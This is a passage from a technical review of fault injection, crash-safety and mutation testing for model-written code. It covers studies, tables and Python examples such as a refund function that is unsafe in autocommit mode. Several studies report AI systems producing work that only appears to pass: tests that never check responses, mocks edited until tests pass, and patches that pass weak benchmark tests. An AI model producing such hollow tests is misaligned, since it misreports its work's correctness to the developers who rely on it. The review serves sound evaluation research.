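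These faults were changes to the source code rather than failed calls, but the aim was still to test how the rest of the system handled them. Each of the 122 runs started a virtual machine, attached a storage volume to it, wrote and read data, and then deleted everything. The researchers checked for error responses, warnings in the logs and unusable resources, and recorded whether the altered code had run. The fairest comparison covers the 37 functions that all three injectors altered, 20 of them in Nova, the part of OpenStack that runs virtual machines.

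| Outcome | ProFIPy | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered code ran (of 37) | 34 | 36 | 37 |
| Observable failure (of 37) | 19 | 18 | 22 |
| Crash at start-up (of 20 in Nova) | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Silent failure (of 20 in Nova) | 7 | 2 | 4 |

The three injectors caused failures about equally often, but the models' faults more often stopped a service from starting. Such a crash reveals little about error handling, because any test would notice it. ProFIPy's smaller changes tended to leave the program running with bad data, which is a harder test of the surrounding code. These differences are suggestive at best, because they come from only 20 functions and one workload on an old version of OpenStack that needs Python 2.7.

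The study is more persuasive about how to detect failures. One of Qwen's faults made OpenStack report that it had attached a volume when the volume was unusable, and only the attempt to write and read data revealed the problem. A fault with no visible effect is harder to interpret. Depending on the injector, between 47% and 75% of the faults in Cinder, OpenStack's storage service, caused no observable failure. Cinder's exception handling contained many of these faults, but others may have affected something the test didn't examine, or may have made no real difference to the program.

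### Models as testers

Writing failure tests is laborious, so researchers have tried using models to write them. In *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications*, Tigulla and Vieira (2026) had three open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters write tests for two demonstration web shops, each built from small networked services. The tests sent missing, empty or malformed values. Across seven styles of prompt, the models produced 663 tests in 38 usable runs. The tests found nine distinct combinations of request, field and bad value that caused a server error in one shop, and 14 in the other.

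The best single run found five of the nine and eight of the 14. The prompt mattered more than the model. When the prompt listed exactly which bad values to send, all the models found the same failures. When it said only to replace a value with null, they always sent an empty field and never left the field out, although the two can crash a program in different ways. They left fields out only after seeing an example. But only the least detailed prompt led a model to try checking out with an empty cart, because the more detailed ones directed attention to individual fields.

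One of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder, found all 14 known failures in the second shop across its runs under three prompts. The list includes only failures that at least one of the 38 runs found, so the shop may have others that every run missed.

The study also shows two ways a failure test can go wrong. When prompted to criticise and revise its own work, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote tests that sent the right requests but never checked the response, so all of them passed. In the second shop, the currency and shipping services returned errors for every input, valid or not. Checkout depends on both services, and ten of the 14 failures involved checkout, so some of them might have occurred even with valid data. A successful normal run, step 1 of the procedure, would have ruled this out. The researchers report that they tried several configurations but could not get the two services to work.

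Even a correct version of these tests would miss silent failures, because it would count only server errors. A web service built around `pay` would return "paid" despite the failure and so pass the tests.

**Automated chaos engineering.** Chaos engineering applies fault injection to a whole running system. Engineers define the system's normal state, such as 95% of requests finishing within half a second, predict that it will hold during a particular fault, inject the fault, and change the system if the prediction fails. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajiri, 2025) presents ChaosEater, which uses GPT-4o to carry out every step. GPT-4o writes the checks as scripts, and the results of running them, rather than the model's own judgement, determine whether the system has passed.

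The researchers tested ChaosEater on two systems with planted weaknesses, five times each. The first was a single web server configured never to restart after a crash. ChaosEater fixed it in all five runs, at an average of 11 minutes and $0.21. The second was Sock Shop, a demonstration shop with 29 configuration files, in which the front end had only one copy running while the other services had two. ChaosEater fixed it in four of the five runs, at an average of 25 minutes and $0.84. In the remaining run, it finished its experiment without changing anything.

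These weaknesses are well known and have standard remedies. ChaosEater can also edit only the configuration files that set things like how many copies of a service run and whether they restart. Such edits help when a server fails, but a second copy of `place_order` would still refund orders that are in the database. Generated applications need both kinds of test, because even a correct handler can't run if its server fails and never restarts.

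### Fakes, timing and combinations

A fake service can be wrong in the same way as the code it tests. The repaired `place_order` passes with a fake gateway that raises `TimeoutError` when a reply gets lost, even if the real gateway's library raises its own exception class. A fake may also succeed where the real service returns an error. Version 1 of Stripe's API can return a stored "500" error when a program retries with the same key, whereas a simple fake would return the successful charge. The risk is greater when one model writes both the function and the fake, because the same wrong assumption can end up in both. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping the real client library, connecting it to the provider's test environment and interrupting the network between them.

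Because of timing, the same injected fault may cause a failure in one run but not in the next, for example when the code waits a random time between retries or runs processes in parallel. Fixing the random seed and using a simulated clock removes part of the variation. Yuan and colleagues judged that a unit test could control the timing in 53% of the failures that did not occur every time. For the rest, a tester has to repeat the run and report how often it failed. A model may also write a good handler on one attempt and none on the next, so a fair test of a model injects the same faults into several of its solutions to each task.

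Combinations of faults soon become too numerous to run. With the look-up added, the repaired `place_order` makes six different outside calls: the charge, the order row, the look-up, the refund, the receipt and the queue for unsent receipts. Five fault types for each call give 30 single faults, 375 pairs affecting two different calls, and 46,655 combinations if each call has at most one fault. Many of these cannot happen, because the function requests a refund only after the insertion has failed. But some pairs matter, such as when the database saves the row but its reply is lost, and it then rejects the look-up. The function then cannot determine whether to refund the customer, and the specification has no row for that case.

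Yuan and colleagues found that 90% of the failures in their sample needed no more than three events, though they counted ordinary events such as starting a service as well as faults. This suggests testing each fault alone, then the pairs in which the second fault affects the response to the first. Careful planning also greatly reduces the number of runs. In HDFS, Wasabi would have needed 7,834 runs to inject every exception in every relevant test, but testing each retry location only once reduced this to 110.

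### When an agent's own tool calls fail

Other studies inject faults into the calls that an AI agent makes while it works, such as when it books a flight through an airline's website. Their results don't carry over to code that a model writes, because an agent can read an unexpected error message and change its plan, while a program can respond only as its error handlers specify. *Safe by Accident* points out that the code also keeps running long after the model has finished writing it.

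In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o carried out tasks such as booking meetings and processing returns while some of their tool calls failed. When each fault type was tested separately, agents succeeded in 98.75% of episodes with timeouts and 93.75% with rate limits, where a service rejects requests because it has received too many. Each fault was tested in 80 episodes, so the difference is four episodes. The injector returned the timeout error without running the tool, so retrying was always safe and no agent had to handle a booking that had gone through without a reply. This makes the timeout result less reassuring.

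Permanent faults are much harder for agents because retrying does not help. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) tested agents with a mix of faults, many of them permanent, and the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters did not keep a larger share of its normal score than one with 20 billion.

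*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested lost and delayed replies. The study replayed the same recorded model responses through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions, so any difference in results came from that software, not the model. Simpler versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. The full version, which used idempotency keys and checked the target system's records afterwards, never repeated it. Without the check, the software still produced no duplicates but could not determine whether the action had taken place.

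## Crashing and re-running generated code

When a deployment restarts a server, or the operating system kills a process for using too much memory, the program stops between two statements and no `except` block runs to clean up. An operator or a scheduler then usually starts the job again. A program is crash-safe if its data is correct after the re-run, no matter where it was interrupted.

For generated code to be safe to re-run after a crash, the crash must not leave data half-updated, with money gone from one account but not added to another, and the re-run must not repeat work already done. A transaction prevents half-updated data by saving a group of database changes either completely or not at all. It cannot undo an email or a card payment, so a program that sends those also needs a record of what it has done, or an idempotency key.

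The repaired `place_order` handled eight of the nine injected faults, but it would fail a crash test. If the process crashes just before sending the receipt, the idempotency key prevents a second charge on the re-run, but the function tries to insert the same order row again. If the table accepts each order ID only once, the database raises an error and the customer never gets a receipt. The function should check for the row before inserting it. The nine scenarios could not reveal this mistake because each ran the function only once.

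*Safe by Accident*, a November 2026 study from the Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology, appears to be the first to crash model-written application code and examine what a re-run leaves behind. The researchers tested 9,100 solutions that ten models wrote for 24 everyday backend tasks.

### A refund in two transaction modes

One task asks for a function that refunds an order as store credit. The following code is a reconstruction from the study's description of one model's answer:

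```python
def refund_order(conn, order_id):
    customer, total, status = conn.execute(
        "SELECT customer_id, total, status FROM orders WHERE id = ?",
        (order_id,)).fetchone()
    if status != "paid":
        return
    conn.execute("UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + ? WHERE id = ?",
                 (total, customer))
    # suppose the server restarts here
    conn.execute("UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE id = ?",
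                 (order_id,))
    conn.commit()
```

The function passes every functional test. Whether it survives the restart depends on how the caller opened `conn`, the database connection. By default, Python's `sqlite3` library opens a transaction automatically before the first change and keeps it open until `commit()`. In autocommit mode, which a caller selects with `isolation_level=None`, the database saves each statement as soon as it runs. For an order worth 50, the two modes give different results:

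| Mode | Before | After the crash | After the re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Credit 0, order paid | Credit 0, order paid | Credit 50, order refunded |
| Autocommit | Credit 0, order paid | Credit 50, order paid | Credit 100, order refunded |

If the function crashes between the two updates, the database discards the unfinished refund in the default mode and the re-run starts from the beginning, but in autocommit mode the re-run gives the customer the money a second time. Swapping the updates would not help, because a crash between them would then leave the order marked as refunded without giving the customer anything. Adding `conn.execute("BEGIN")` before the first update opens a transaction explicitly and makes the function safe in both modes.

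### The crash harness

The researchers built a harness, a program that runs and checks other programs, to do this for every solution:

1. It runs the solution normally in both modes and checks the result. It judges only code that gives the right result in the default mode.
2. It notes every point where the code is about to change something: a database statement or commit, a file write, renaming or deletion, or an email.
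3. It crashes the solution just before one of these points. In a loop, it uses the first, middle and last repetition, with at most 40 points per solution.
4. It runs the solution again with the same arguments in a fresh process.
5. It inspects the data and records whether the job recovered, did something twice, stayed half-done or failed on the re-run. It then moves on to the next crash point.

The harness crashes code in two ways. A soft crash raises the error a call would raise if it failed, so the solution's error handlers can respond. A hard crash ends the process immediately. The main study ran 202,401 scenarios, an average of about 22 per solution.

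Some unsafe solutions unexpectedly looked safe when re-run within the same second, because they built "unique" keys from the clock and so reused the original key. A re-run one second later produced a new key and revealed the problem. The harness therefore simulates the clock and starts each re-run ten minutes after the original. The researchers also wrote 58 reference solutions with known properties, and the harness had to classify all of them correctly before each round of testing.

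A working solution falls into one of three classes:

| Class | Crashes in the default mode | Crashes in autocommit mode |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | At least one leaves data half-updated | Not relevant |
| Safe by accident | None leaves data half-updated | At least one does, or the code does not work there |
| Safe by design | None leaves data half-updated | None leaves data half-updated |

For most tasks, these classes ignore repeated work, so a solution that is "safe by design" may still send an email twice. Eight tasks, such as a resumable import, exist to finish interrupted work. For those, a solution is also unsafe if a re-run fails or repeats something. Code is "fully crash-safe" if it works in both modes and finishes the job exactly once after any crash.

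### How much of the code survived

The researchers ran six of the models on their own hardware, all code models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. They used the other four through APIs: Gemma 4 26B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5. With a plain prompt that did not mention crashes, 2,049 of 2,400 solutions worked. Of these, 39% were unsafe even in the default mode (95% confidence interval: 29% to 49%).

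Of the 1,092 working database solutions that survived every crash in the default mode, 54% (interval 41% to 66%) left the database half-updated after at least one crash in autocommit mode.

| Measure, with the plain prompt | Local models | API models |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in the default mode | 50% | 26% |
| Database code safe in the default mode but not in autocommit | 65% | 44% |
| Repeated work on a re-run | 33% | 18% |
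| Fully crash-safe | 7% | 33% |

The share of code that was fully crash-safe ranged from 2% for Qwen3-Coder-30B to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5. Even for Claude Sonnet 5, the safest model in the default mode, the unsafe share rose from 7% to 31% when the researchers switched its database code to autocommit. The two groups of models differ in size, age and whether they reason before answering, so the gap between them can't be attributed to any one of these differences. The comparison between modes avoids this problem because the researchers tested the same code at the same crash points in both modes.

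In the default mode, none of the working solutions to the money-transfer and refund tasks was unsafe, but 39% of the money-transfer solutions were safe only by accident, compared with 74% of the refund solutions. Models opened a transaction more often in the money-transfer task, possibly because moving money between accounts is the textbook example of a transaction.

The automatic transaction also doesn't cover every statement. According to Python's *sqlite3* documentation, the library opens one only before an `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` or `REPLACE` statement. Adding a column to a table uses a different statement, so the change is permanent immediately. In the one task that required adding a column, 98% of the local models' working code was unsafe in the default mode. A crash can leave the new column in place but empty, and a simple re-run then fails when it tries to add the column again.

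Database transactions did not protect work done outside the database. On tasks that combined a database with a file, cache or email, 60% of working code was unsafe, as was 68% on tasks that used only files. In one typical solution, an email worker sent each message before recording it as sent. When the worker crashed between the two steps, the re-run sent the message again. The solution did not use an idempotency key, which would have taken one extra argument, even though the prompt mentioned that the email client accepted one.

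**Error handlers made almost no difference.** Handlers can catch soft crashes but not hard ones, so if they had protected much of the data, soft crashes would have done less damage. The two kinds of crash led to different verdicts for only five solutions. The order and grouping of the writes mattered far more, so inspecting handlers would miss most of these faults. For example, `refund_order` has no handler to inspect, and a single successful refund runs every line except the early `return`.

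Handlers still matter outside the harness, which always re-runs the job after a crash. In real use, a handler like the one in `pay` could catch the error and report success, and the operator would then have no reason to run the job again.

### Why `with conn:` misleads reviewers

A reviewer who knows about transactions might look for a block like this:

```python
with conn:
    conn.execute("UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + ? WHERE id = ?",
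                 (total, customer))
    conn.execute("UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE id = ?",
                 (order_id,))
```

A `with conn:` block ends a transaction but doesn't start one. If a transaction is open when the block finishes, the block commits it, or undoes it if there was an exception. In the default mode, the first `UPDATE` opens a transaction, so the two updates form a single transaction, as the code suggests. In autocommit mode no transaction is open, so the `with` block has no effect and the updates aren't grouped.

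The researchers sorted the working database code by how it controlled transactions:

| Style | Share of database code | Safe by accident |
|---|---|---|
| No transaction control | 70% | 42% |
| `with conn:` block | 12% | 73% |
| Explicit `BEGIN` | 19% | 0% |

The `with` block misleads people too. In a thread on Python's bug tracker that was already almost ten years old, a programmer, Kodiologist (2022), described combining `isolation_level = None` with a `with` block and spending a long time working out why the program wrote so slowly. It was slow because the block had not started a transaction.

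Putting `BEGIN` on the first line inside the block fixes the problem in both modes the study tested. This fix may stop working, because Python plans to change the default to a mode in which a transaction is always open, and SQLite raises an error if a program tries to begin a second one. Code that has to run in all three modes should check `conn.in_transaction` before running `BEGIN`. The new default would also protect much of the code that is now safe only by accident, as long as callers don't override it.

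### Warning the model, asking for safety and repairing the code

The researchers also added one sentence to the prompt to see whether the models would write safer code. The table shows how much of the working database code was unsafe in autocommit mode.

| Added sentence | Local models | API models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 54% |
| The code will run in production | 73% | 43% |
| The connection is in autocommit mode | 74% | 25% |
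| Data must stay consistent after a crash, and re-running must be safe | 52% | 27% |

Naming autocommit mode in the prompt made no significant difference to the local models, which kept relying on a transaction despite being told they would not get one. The API models improved by 30 percentage points. To check whether any technical note would have made them more careful, the researchers gave two of them, Gemma 4 and Flash-Lite, a note saying that the connection was in the default mode. That note reduced their unsafe share by only 5 or 6 points, and naming autocommit reduced it by a further 32.

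Asking directly for crash safety helped both groups, but not equally. In the default mode, 6% of the API models' working code was still unsafe, compared with 37% of the local models'. The share of code that repeated work fell from 18% to 0.3% for the API models, but only from 33% to 29% for the local models. The local models also produced less working code. If broken code counts as a failure, their gain in the default mode shrinks from 14 percentage points to seven and is no longer statistically significant.

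Even when prompts explicitly asked for safe code, the library still provided some of the safety. With that request, only 2% of Gemma 4's working code was unsafe in the default mode, but 51% of its database code was unsafe in autocommit. When the prompt also named the mode, the autocommit figure fell to 2%. An evaluator who tested only the default mode would have concluded that the request alone had solved the problem.

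Each of the ten models then tried to fix 265 unsafe solutions written by the local models. A repair counted only if the code worked and passed every crash scenario in both modes, including the checks for repeated work. The API models fixed 85% to 98% on the first attempt, depending on the model and the feedback, and 95% to 99% after a second. The local models fixed 1% to 52% on the first attempt, and the best reached 61% after a second.

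Detailed feedback added little. Compared with a general statement that the code was not crash-safe, telling the model which crash had caused the failure raised the average success rate by about three points, and giving it the findings of a static check raised it by about five. The strong models could evidently write safe code once they were told it was needed. Among the weaker models, 13% to 34% of repairs introduced a kind of failure that the original code did not have, compared with 0% to 7% for the API models. The study didn't measure what a repair pass does to code that is already safe.

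### Testing under a second configuration

A single test environment can hide a fault by supplying protection that the code lacks. The study's method for detecting this should work for other kinds of protection too:

1. List what the test environment does automatically that the code might depend on, such as opening transactions or retrying requests.
2. For each item, find a realistic setting that turns it off.
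3. Check that the code still works normally with that setting.
4. Run the same crash scenarios under both settings.

Code that passes under both settings does not depend on the setting, but if it passes only under the more forgiving one, the environment provided the protection. Step 3 matters because code might fail under the second setting just because it is incompatible with that setting. In the study, all the code that was safe by accident still worked in autocommit mode until something crashed it.

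Earlier work also changed the configuration to find faults. *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) aimed to catch configuration changes that would break a system in production. The crash study uses a similar comparison to find out how much of a passing result is due to the code.

Django's *Database transactions* guide explains that Django runs in autocommit mode by default, but that its `TestCase` class wraps each test in a transaction. If a crash test killed a process inside such a test, the database would discard everything the test had written and the data would look clean, even though the completed writes would remain in production. Django's `TransactionTestCase` commits its changes, so it is a better basis for a crash test, though it is slower.

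Django also has a setting, `ATOMIC_REQUESTS`, that wraps each web request in a transaction. A refund function could therefore be safe when a customer's request calls it but unsafe when a background job does. Psycopg, a Python driver for the PostgreSQL database, by default starts a transaction before any operation, even a simple query, unless the program connects with `autocommit=True`, according to its *Transactions management* page. Psycopg's `with conn.transaction():` block does open a transaction, so a reviewer can trust it more than the similar-looking block in `sqlite3`.

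### How far the results extend

The 39% depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Only 8% of working code was unsafe on the eleven database-only tasks, so a benchmark of only those tasks would have produced a far lower figure, and a benchmark of file tasks would have produced a higher one. The 54% also depends on the choice of tasks. Among solutions that were safe in the default mode, 70% failed in autocommit on database-only tasks, compared with 3% on tasks with an outside effect. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves instead of sampling them from real work, so neither figure estimates how much deployed code is unsafe.

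It is also debatable whether relying on the default mode is a mistake. PEP 249, Python's standard for database libraries, requires autocommit to be off initially, so a function that expects a transaction relies on a published convention. The researchers reply that code that ends a transaction by calling `commit()` should also start it. They accept, however, that the model is not at fault when given the plain prompt. The 54% is best understood as a measure of reliance on a setting. How often that reliance corrupts data depends on how many callers use autocommit, which the study did not measure.

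There is no human baseline, but people have also written software that depends on the file system saving data in a particular way. In *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal*, Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues (2014) examined eleven widely used systems, including Git, PostgreSQL and SQLite, and found 60 places where a crash could cause harm if the file system didn't behave as the software needed. Git, for example, needed some data to reach the disk before it renamed a file. One common configuration of the Linux file system ext3 kept that order, but the same mode of its successor, ext4, did not unless the user turned on a special option. Roughly half of the 60 weaknesses could cause problems on file systems in use at the time. These mature programs had much more complex storage code than a refund function, so the count isn't a rate that can be compared with the models'.

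The work of Pillai and colleagues also points to crashes that the newer study leaves out. The newer study's harness does not simulate a power cut, which can lose or reorder writes that the program treats as saved. Code that is safe by design in the study could therefore still lose data on some file systems. The harness also stops at 40 crash points, so the reported unsafe rates are minimums.

A real process can die while a request is on its way to a payment gateway, and crashing the program just before a call doesn't reproduce this. The re-run might look for an existing charge, find none and charge the card before the original request arrives. Li (2026) proved in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that looking first cannot prevent this unless there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive. Until the original request arrives, the program gets the same answers as if it had been lost,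 and a lost request would have to be sent again. Using the same idempotency key for both requests prevents the second charge, because the gateway ignores whichever request arrives second.

Li's experiments tested the actions of AI agents, not the code they write, but the results show how large this gap in testing could be. The strongest models duplicated a timed-out action in 0.5% of episodes when they could look up whether it had taken effect, but in 56% when the request was still in transit. Agents used idempotency keys in 98% of episodes when every action accepted one, but in the crash study, many solutions to the plain prompt ignored the key they were offered. Li told the agents to make every action happen exactly once, which may explain part of the difference.

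The models in the crash study wrote each solution in a single answer, without tools or a chance to run tests. A coding agent might do better, though tests in the default mode would not reveal the dependence on the library. None of the ten models was among the strongest available in late 2026. Newer models may well have lower unsafe rates, but the results for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 suggest that evaluators should check this in both modes before assuming it.

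The harness's verdicts seem reliable. Two people independently judged 48 randomly selected solutions without seeing the harness's results, and both agreed with it on 43. The disagreements over the other five were about how to apply the rules, such as whether a leftover file that no database record refers to counts as half-updated data. Repeating the whole study gave identical outcomes in all 202,401 scenarios, which rules out random variation in the harness but not a mistake in its design. No reply or independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The researchers plan to release the tasks, harness and generated code once a journal or conference accepts the paper.

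## Mutation testing of error handlers

Fault injection shows whether code copes with a failure, while mutation testing shows whether the code's tests would detect that it didn't cope. A tool makes a small deliberate change to a copy of the program, called a mutant, such as deleting the code that issues a refund, and runs the tests again. The tests kill the mutant if at least one of them fails, and the mutant survives if they all pass. When a mutant survives, a person or a model could make the same mistake without failing a test.

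Some changes make no difference to what the program does. No test can kill such an equivalent mutant, so the mutation score leaves it out:

mutation score = killed mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The mutation score measures how well the tests detect changes to the program, not whether the program is correct. If `place_order` wrongly refunds an order that is in the database, a test that expects the refund will still kill mutants. The tool also can't mutate error handlers that don't exist. The naive `place_order` has none, so its tests could score 100% even though the function met the specification in only two of the nine fault scenarios.

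### Five operators for failure paths

A mutation operator is a rule for making one kind of change to code. Most standard operators alter comparisons, arithmetic or return values, but the five below target failure paths. The examples change the version of the repaired `place_order` that includes the look-up and so passes all nine scenarios.

| Operator | Change to `place_order` | What a test must do to kill the mutant |
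|---|---|---|
| Empty the handler | Do nothing when the mail server refuses a receipt | Make the mail server refuse, then check the queue |
| Widen the caught type | Catch `Exception` instead of `ConnectionRefusedError` around the charge | Decline the card, then check for `CardDeclined` |
| Replace a raise with a default return | Return "confirmed" instead of raising `OrderFailed` | Make the database refuse the row, then check the result |
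| Remove a retry limit | Keep trying until a charge goes through | Make the gateway refuse every connection, and set a time limit |
| Drop a rollback | Raise `OrderFailed` without refunding the charge | Make the database refuse the row, then count the refunds |

An ordinary test, in which every call succeeds, kills none of these mutants. The nine fault scenarios kill two of them, the default return and the endless retry, if the tests check only what the function returns or raises. If the tests also count charges, rows, receipts and queued messages, they kill four. The widened handler survives because none of the nine scenarios includes a declined card, so the tester knows to add one. With that mutant, the function would try a declined card twice more and then report that the payment service was unavailable.

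A test can kill a mutant only if it runs the changed code, the change affects what the program does, and the test checks that effect. Handler mutants usually survive because nothing makes a call fail, so the changed code never runs. In the agents' pull requests that Dipongkor and colleagues studied, for instance, the tests missed more than 80% of the try-catch lines, and a mutant on any of those lines would have survived. Without fault injection, a low mutation score for handlers may only show what a coverage report already does. With fault injection, the score also shows whether the tests check what the handlers do.

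### A worked score

Suppose a tool makes 20 mutants of a module, 12 on the normal path and eight in error handlers. The tests kill all 12 on the normal path but only two in the handlers. One of the six survivors behaves the same as the original code, because it changes `except OSError` to `except (OSError, TimeoutError)`, and `TimeoutError` is a subclass of `OSError` in Python.

| Part of the module | Mutants | Equivalent | Killed | Score |
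|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal path | 12 | 0 | 12 | 100% |
| Error handlers | 8 | 1 | 2 | 29% (2 of 7) |
| Whole module | 20 | 1 | 14 | 74% (14 of 19) |

A team that looked only at the 74% would not learn that its tests miss five of the seven real changes to its handlers. The handler score is also less stable because it is based on only seven mutants. Killing one more would raise it from 29% to 43%, so a fair comparison between test suites needs handler mutants from many modules.

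### Mutants of SWE-bench's reference patches

A benchmark's tests should reject wrong solutions, and mutating the reference patch is one way to produce them. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) mutated the reference patches of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and ran the benchmark's tests on the results. They used 32 fixed operators and asked GPT-5-mini for ten variants per task that resembled a developer's slightly wrong fix. In 385 tasks (77%), at least one variant passed every test.

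That percentage may be too high. The researchers used a language model to screen out variants equivalent to the reference patch, and it may have missed some. They then had GPT-5-mini write tests that the reference patch passed and a surviving variant failed. After they removed tests that depended on details of the reference patch, 211 tasks (42%) still had at least one such test, so the variant in those tasks definitely behaved differently. The original tests for these tasks ran only 41% of the lines in and around the fix, on average, and the new tests raised this to 52%.

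Two of the fixed operators deal with exceptions: one changes an exception's type, and the other replaces a `raise` with the no-op `pass`. The first produced nine of the 209 survivors from fixed operators, and the second produced none. Among the 1,915 survivors that the model wrote, 33 mainly changed a `try` or `raise` statement. These counts may be low because few of the fixes contained handlers to mutate, so they don't show that the tests check exceptions well. Calculating a survival rate would also require the number of such mutants at the start.

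Replacing a condition with `False` produced 55 of the 209 surviving mutants, more than any other fixed operator. This change disables whatever the condition controls. Some of the 55 may have disabled guard clauses that reject bad input, but the published categories don't separate those from other conditions.

One survivor does involve a failure path. The task changes how Django starts PostgreSQL's command-line program. The benchmark's test replaces the real launch with a mock that always succeeds, so a variant that skipped error checking passed. *SWE-ABS* describes another gap in the same task. Twenty-five patches by coding agents passed without converting the password to text, which the operating system requires, because the test used only a password that was already text.

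### How many accepted patches are wrong

*SWE-ABS* also measured how much such gaps inflate scores. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), lowering the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

The first set of stronger tests, which a model wrote from the issue and the reference patch, exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised this only to 198, while adding tests aimed at surviving mutants raised it to 251. Most of the increase therefore came from checking behaviour more closely rather than from running more code.

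Stronger tests can also be unfair if they require details specific to the reference patch. A manual review found this problem in the new tests for 53 tasks, and the researchers corrected them. Excluding those tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. Li and colleagues' own tests had a smaller effect, lowering the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points, compared with an average of 14.6 points in *SWE-ABS*. The studies evaluated different agents and used different models to write the tests, so neither figure is a fixed property of the benchmark.

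Neither study counts errors in failure paths separately. Two *SWE-ABS* researchers sorted 100 rejected patches by cause and attributed 47 to logic errors and 35 to incomplete fixes. A missing handler could belong in either group. *SWE-ABS* warns that patches that pass weak tests may leave out error handling, but it doesn't measure how often. Li and colleagues examined 66 rejected patches and found that 36 failed on new inputs, 27 failed when a test followed the data through several functions, and three failed after an object had changed state. Some of the new inputs were invalid values that the code should have refused, so the first group includes some failure behaviour, but none of the groups is for calls that fail.

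### Lax tests for bug fixes

Coding agents often write a test that reproduces a bug before or while they fix it. The usual standard is that the test fails on the faulty code and passes on the correct fix. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (July 2026) shows that a test can meet this standard and still pass on many wrong fixes.

The researchers had a model write 280 deliberately wrong fixes for each task by mutating the correct one. They ran each wrong fix against both the generated test and the developers' test. They called a generated test lax if at least 20.2% of the wrong fixes passed it but failed the developers' test, and rigorous if the share was lower. If a generated test didn't meet the usual standard, typically because it rejected the correct fix, they called it misaligned instead. The researchers then gave the tests to a repair agent and compared its success rate with and without them.

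| Kind of test | Cases | Bugs fixed without the test | Bugs fixed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

Only the rigorous tests helped, though both the rigorous and the lax tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct fix. The 20.2% threshold is the median, but the rigorous tests also did better at every other threshold the researchers tried.

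One of the five rules for writing wrong fixes, "symptom suppression", is close to a handler operator. It includes wrapping the faulty code in a `try` block that swallows the exception. If a bug report describes a crash and the test checks only that nothing crashes, this change passes and turns the crash into a silent failure. The main results combine all five rules, so they don't show how often lax tests accept a swallowed exception. The developers' test is also the standard for judging generated tests, so if it never makes a call fail, a generated test that ignores failures won't count as lax.

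The study also shows a risk in letting one agent write both the fix and the test. Both were wrong in 19.9% of tasks, compared with the 10.6% expected if the two kinds of error were independent. The fix and the test could also be wrong together when the code has to handle lost replies or other failures.

### Mocks that run but behave wrongly

A test of a failure path usually needs a mock to make a dependency fail. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that resembles `place_order`. A function may ask a bank to authorise a payment up to three times, but should retry only after a timeout. In the test, a mock bank times out on the first call and approves every later one. The correct function stops after the second call, while a faulty version makes a third. Both return `True`, so the test catches the mistake only by checking that the function called the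 bank exactly twice.

The researchers assembled test suites for 165 pieces of code from open-source Java and Python projects. They removed the mocks, their stubs (preset responses that can either return a value or throw an exception), and the checks on how the code called the mocks. Six models and three coding agents then had to write the missing parts.

The agents were better at getting tests to run than at reproducing the right behaviour. All three used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On its own, the model produced passing tests for 44% of the Java suites, compared with 71% to 89% inside the agents. In Python, however, 66% of the stubs the model wrote alone gave the same response as the reference, compared with an average of 54% inside the agents. An agent can keep editing a mock until the test passes, but a passing test doesn't guarantee that the mock behaves like what it replaces.

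These scores combine stubs that return values with stubs that throw exceptions, so the study doesn't isolate failure paths either. It also compares each mock with one written by a person, not with the real service.

Ning and colleagues also designed five mutation operators for the calls between a function and its dependencies. These duplicate a call, delete one, change an argument, insert a forbidden call or swap the order of two calls. Standard mutation tools were unsuitable because ordinary output checks tended to catch their mutants before the checks on calls could. Several of the operators would suit failure paths. For example, deleting a call could remove a refund, and duplicating one could charge a card twice. The agents' higher pass rates did not consistently lead to better detection of these mutants.

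### Whether mutants resemble models' mistakes

A mutation score is useful only if tests that kill mutants also catch real mistakes. There is a lot of evidence that this holds for code written by people. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether it also holds for code written by models.

The study collected 6,066 faulty Python programs from five models and had a model write tests for them. It then built suites by adding randomly chosen tests until each suite matched the full set on statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. It counted a fault as triggered if a test made the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, and as detected if the test also reported a problem.

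Suites chosen by mutation score triggered 32.2% of the faults, compared with 32.9% for statement coverage and 38.9% for branch coverage. All three kinds of suite detected only about 1% to 2% of the faults. The tests often triggered a fault but expected the wrong output, which Hamidi and colleagues attribute to models treating the faulty program's output as correct. A high mutation score could not prevent this, because the researchers counted a mutant as killed whenever its output differed from the original program's, whether or not the test checked that output.

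When a model wrote new expected values from the task description without seeing the code, fault detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average in the suites chosen by mutation score but did not change in those chosen by coverage. The difference is hard to explain, because correct expected values should help any suite that triggers a fault.

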